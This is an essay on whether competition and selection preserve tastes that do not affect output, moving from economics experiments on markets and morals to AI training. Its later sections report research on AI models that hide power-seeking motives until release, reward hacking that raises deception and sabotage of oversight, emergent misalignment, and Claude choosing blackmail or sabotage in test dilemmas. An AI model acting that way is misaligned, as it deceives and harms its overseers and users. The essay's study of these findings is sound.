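A prejudiced customer who pays extra for a male barber can spend less on something else and save as much as before, like the owner in the investor models who preferred expensive concerts. He gets fewer haircuts or other pleasures for his money, but he doesn't become poorer than other people who save at the same rate.

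Customers can also help kinder practices survive. Eggs from caged hens cost less to produce than free-range eggs, but free-range farms stay in business because some shoppers pay more for their eggs. An owner who cares about hens can therefore keep them free-range without losing money, and an owner who doesn't care may do the same.

Economists have sometimes missed the importance of what customers will pay because they measured productivity by the value of a firm's sales. A firm can have high sales for its costs because it makes a lot or because it charges a lot. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that firms with higher physical productivity (more output from the same inputs) tended to charge lower prices. Efficiency and customer demand had separate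 effects on which firms survived, and earlier studies had underestimated both effects by combining them.

Suppose two bakeries each spend 95 a day. One makes 110 loaves and sells them for 0.90 each, taking in 99 for a profit of 4. The other makes 100 loaves, but customers like them enough to pay 1.00 each, so it makes a profit of 5. The first is 10 percent more productive, but the second has more money to help it survive a bad year or open another shop.

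An em with an unusual way of working could likewise survive by pleasing customers who knew about it, even if others produced more. Hellerstein and colleagues studied factories, whose customers rarely meet the workers, so they thought customers were unlikely to explain their results. Customers who buy contracts or software from ems might know just as little about who did the work, unless the seller told them and could prove it.

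### Tastes that cost nothing

The researchers in these studies inferred prejudice from wages, staff and job offers, so they could detect it only if it affected what a firm did. None of the studies recorded what music the owners liked or what they thought about while working. The results therefore cannot directly show what happens to a taste that changes neither output nor cost.

Competition can be slow to remove even a taste that costs money. Large plants that gave up substantial profits by employing few women did not clearly lose ground over five years. If competition acts on owners mainly through the money their tastes cost them, it would put even less pressure on a taste that costs nothing, such as a love of quartets. In Becker's terms, an owner who loves quartets but doesn't care what his workers listen to has a discrimination coefficient (d) of zero.

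This comparison gives less reason to expect costly tastes to survive in an em economy. The plants that Hellerstein and colleagues studied were established in their industries, and competitors needed years to build factories and train staff. If an em firm could copy trained workers in days, a new competitor might need only computers and customers. An owner who paid 10 percent more for workers who shared his taste in music could then lose his market in well under five years.

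Researchers could test for selection on free tastes by asking thousands of business owners what music they like and checking later which firms had closed. If owners who loved quartets failed more often, the researchers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a tendency to open unprofitable concert cafés. Pager's study had 139 firms in total, but researchers would need about 23,000 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 17 and 18 percent. Even a study that large could miss a disadvantage of one part in a thousand per round of copying, which would still make a line of ems negligible after 10,000 rounds.

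## Experiments with people in markets and with trained AI models

Experimenters can choose at random who competes, which lets them estimate how the same people would have behaved with less competition. Business records cannot show this. AI developers can do something similar by rewarding a model for one thing and then checking what else about it has changed. Neither kind of experiment lets workers become more numerous by earning more, so neither tests market selection directly.

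### A mouse or ten euros

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have been killed without the experiment, and the experimenters bought and looked after any that a participant saved. Some participants chose between receiving €10 and saving the mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and if they agreed, the mouse died.

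Of the people who chose alone, 46 percent (57 of 124) took the €10 and let a mouse die. In the two-person market, 72 percent of sellers (26 of 36) accepted €10 or less. In a larger market, the price of a mouse's life fell steeply. The market made little difference for ordinary goods with no moral significance. This fits the idea that competition puts little pressure on private tastes, but the result only shows how people valued goods during an experiment, not whether people with a particular taste prosper.

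Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objected that "erosion" implies a lasting change in people, which an experiment like theirs cannot show. Breyer and Weimann's *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014) argued that the results support the opposite conclusion.

The comparison was also flawed because the people who chose alone did so once, while the buyers and sellers bargained ten times. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports a study of 666 participants that separated the effect of bargaining from the effect of repetition. Participants could either take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some bargained with a partner over how to split the 20 francs, while others decided alone which splits they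 would accept. Some people in each group did this once and others ten times. The table gives the percentage willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result, but most of the effect came from repetition. Bargaining made almost no difference to people who played once, and the five-point gap among those who played ten times could easily be due to chance.

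Part of the effect of repetition comes from how people were counted. Like Falk and Szech, Bartling and colleagues classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round. Someone with a 10 percent chance of accepting a low price in each round would have a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. When the researchers used each person's median price instead, the share who accepted a low price was about 57 percent whether people bargained or decided alone, still higher than in the one-round groups.

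People did not become steadily greedier over the ten rounds. About 40 percent of those who decided alone never changed their price, and they gave up the donation as readily as people who chose once. The others' prices varied from round to round, and 89 percent of them would have accepted 10 francs or less in their least generous round, compared with 42 percent in their most generous. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice may make people feel entitled to a selfish one later. They do not rule out that markets affect morals in other ways.

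### Forty-five designs for one question

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior. They received 95 designs and randomly selected 50, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, and to the competitive or noncompetitive version within each.

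On average, competition made behavior worse by about 0.085 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen noncompetitor about 52% of the time. The effect was not clearly different from zero in the half of the designs that other teams rated more highly.

Results varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Four designs produced strong evidence that competition made behavior worse, and one produced strong evidence that it made behavior better. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. The mouse experiment is a single design, so it would have been weak evidence about competition in general even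 without the problem of repetition.

The participants competed online against strangers, usually for small sums. They might have behaved differently if their livelihoods had depended on winning.

### What copying the winners would add

Random assignment gives the competitive and noncompetitive groups roughly the same mix of people, so any difference in their behavior comes from how people respond to competition. In the covariance equation for selection, this response is part of E′(Δz), the average change within lines. The covariance term is zero because the experimenters decide how many people of each kind take part, regardless of what those people earn.

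Two of the 45 designs show how different selection would be. In one, people solved puzzles, reported their own scores and received £0.10 for each answer they reported. In the competitive version, they also received £0.70 if they reported more than another randomly chosen participant. Suppose everyone solves ten puzzles but a few liars report twelve. While liars are rare, an honest person earns £1.00 and a liar £1.90. If experimenters filled the next round with copies of the participants in proportion to their earnings, liars would multiply nearly twice as fast as honest people, although nobody had become less honest. Without the bonus, they would multiply only 1.2 times as fast.

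In the other design, people competed at positioning sliders on a screen, and the best in each group of 25 won £10. Afterward, everyone chose how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity. Because generosity had no effect on who won, generous people would keep their share of the population if experimenters copied the winners. But if people had to pay for their own copies, each donation would leave less money for copying, and generous people's share would fall.

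In 26 of the 45 designs, moral behavior affected a person's chance of winning. If people in those designs copied the winners, honesty or generosity would tend to become more or less common, depending on whether the rules rewarded it.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI models, resembles market selection more closely. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely.

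Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris analyze this process in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They use "cognitive pattern" to mean a computation inside the model that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces increase its later influence. In the simplest case, those actions earn a high reward, and training then strengthens whatever produced them.

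In one example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from another AI model. Very different motives could lead to the highest possible reward. The coding model might want reward for its own sake. It might want something in the distant future, such as a world full of paperclips, and seek reward so that its developers will release it with that aim intact. Or it might have a set of separate habits that happen to score well on the training tasks. If all of these motives produce the same behavior, training on this reward cannot select among them.

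Which motives develop then depends on influences other than reward, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. These include what the model learned from text before reinforcement learning and how simple each motive is to represent. They compare the process roughly to Bayesian inference, in which evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. Rewarding only finished contracts would likewise not favor an enthusiastic em over an equally productive anxious one.

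Motives that make no difference in training may matter a great deal later. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen points out that a model that wants power could behave perfectly until its developers release it and it finds an opportunity. He also notes that people differ in how much they want status, risk or children, and that these differences lead to very different lives in modern conditions. A value is therefore output-neutral only for particular kinds of work. A love of string quartets does not affect how an em drafts contracts, but it might affect the em's work if its owner moved it to a job choosing music for films.

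Developers can sometimes expose a hidden motive before release. For example, they might credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wanted reward above all else would accept. Like an em owner's trials, this test makes more of a worker's preferences observable, but it also favors models that hide bad motives well enough to pass.

Mallen considers the original account incomplete because it leaves out how an AI system might change its motives by reflecting on them, which he thinks could matter most. The account also barely covers culture, which he thinks explains much of what people want. Ems could pick up a taste in music from each other, and that taste could spread without making anyone richer.

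### Penalties for long reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning takes more computing time, so developers can subtract a penalty for each token, meaning a word or part of a word:

reward = score − (penalty per token × number of tokens).

Suppose that a correct answer scores 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. A 200-token digression about music then lowers the score by 0.02, so it is worth keeping only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2 percentage points. The penalty is like the time a person loses by daydreaming. In the comments on the post, a reader argued that this kind of pressure for speed is a form of selection on behavior, and the person who replied agreed.

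Developers often add a second penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior. With a standard penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is to multiply the original probability of each response by

exp(reward ÷ β)

and then scale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model originally digresses about quartets 20 percent of the time and about techno another 20 percent, and that neither digression affects its accuracy. If β is 0.01, each digression falls to about 4 percent. They remain equally common because they are equally long. Without the length penalty, each would stay at 20 percent.

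A length penalty applies only to the text a model writes. These models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A preference that never affects the text therefore adds nothing to the penalty, even if some computation in those layers represents it. The same could be true of an em if its software simulated every neuron with the same amount of computation whatever the neuron was doing, in which case a daydream would require extra computation only if it delayed the work.

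Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that pressure to think quickly might favor a model that wants reward directly over one that has to work out how reward would serve a distant aim. The argument that patient agents with any aim can compete equally well doesn't account for the time this extra reasoning takes. But a model with a distant aim could save most of that time by relying on habits and reconsidering them only occasionally.

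### Side effects on values nobody measured

Training can also change values that its reward or examples do not mention. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

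Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models from four families became less aligned after training on insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 percent of prompts outside those subjects.

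*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that training on incorrect advice about many subjects has the same effect. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers in a few subjects, and it became malicious on other subjects too. The reward was only a number, so it could not have taught the model what malice is. They suggest that training may strengthen something the model had already learned. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters, and strengthening or weakening it made models more or less malicious. But rewarding models for cheating on real coding tasks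 increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making the models malicious in general.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that these models acquire an evil character. They compared 12 combinations of models and training data. The trained models tended to give more malicious answers to questions that were closer to the training questions in the original model's internal representations. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. Models merely told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Presenting the same training content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

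If Li and colleagues are right, training a worker to draft contracts should affect its values most in similar situations. A private taste that had little to do with the work would then be fairly safe. But training on tastes can affect other values. One of Li and colleagues' training sets consists of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers (about 6 percent) were misaligned, close to the 4 percent that other researchers found after training on insecure code.

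In these models, a seemingly harmless taste may therefore be connected to how the model treats people. Selecting for or against a visible value could change one that seems private through the same kind of connection.

Developers may also fail to notice such changes. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment they measured. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), however, a model trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers after training on 10,000 examples of good behavior. It behaved well on the eight standard questions, but gave misaligned answers to two of them when the researchers added instructions that resembled its original coding task.

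### Training on actions and training on reasons

Good behavior learned in training does not always carry over as easily to new situations. The AI company Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehavior only from 22 percent to 15 percent, even though the examples closely resembled the test.

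When the researchers used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent. Expanding this training set to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent. Examples in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma achieved the same result with only about 3 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of safety tests. Training on near-copies of the test scenario had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in other situations more often than later models.

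In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave. Without that step, misbehavior was 19 percent. In the insecure-code experiments, training spread malice unless the code had an educational purpose. In both cases, the reasons for an action affected how widely training on it changed other behavior. A customer who pays only for a finished contract gives the worker no particular reason for writing it well. If training on such payments changed an em's other values, the direction of the change might depend on how the em understood the job.

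Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about good AI behavior, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but the later training rewarded harmless behavior, so the result does not show whether the same values would survive a long period in which rewards depended only on output.

### One rewritten model and many existing minds

Training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious by changing its weights, but a market can change a population without changing anyone in it. If owners only copied the ems that earned the most, competition could not make a kind em malicious, though it could produce more copies of an em that already was.

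Suppose that 10 of 100 ems are careless, and 3 of those 10 are cruel. Of the 90 careful ems, 9 are cruel. If careless work is cheaper and customers do not notice the difference, careless ems replace careful ones. The share of cruel ems then rises from 12 percent to 30 percent, even if cruelty has no effect on work or cost and no em changes. If ems who love quartets were equally common in both groups, their share would stay the same.

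How much such links matter depends on which traits tend to occur together in the people whom owners copy. Language models are a poor guide to this because they learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude was much more likely to misbehave when the scenario gave the AI a different name. An em would start with one person's memories and habits, so a change of name would probably not lead it to sabotage.

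Work could still change an em's values, for example if it spent years selling contracts it knew to be defective. Owners who edited ems to make them more productive would have to check, much as AI developers do, whether changing one kind of behavior had affected others. An owner could fix either problem by replacing the changed em with an old copy, but would first have to notice that its values had changed.
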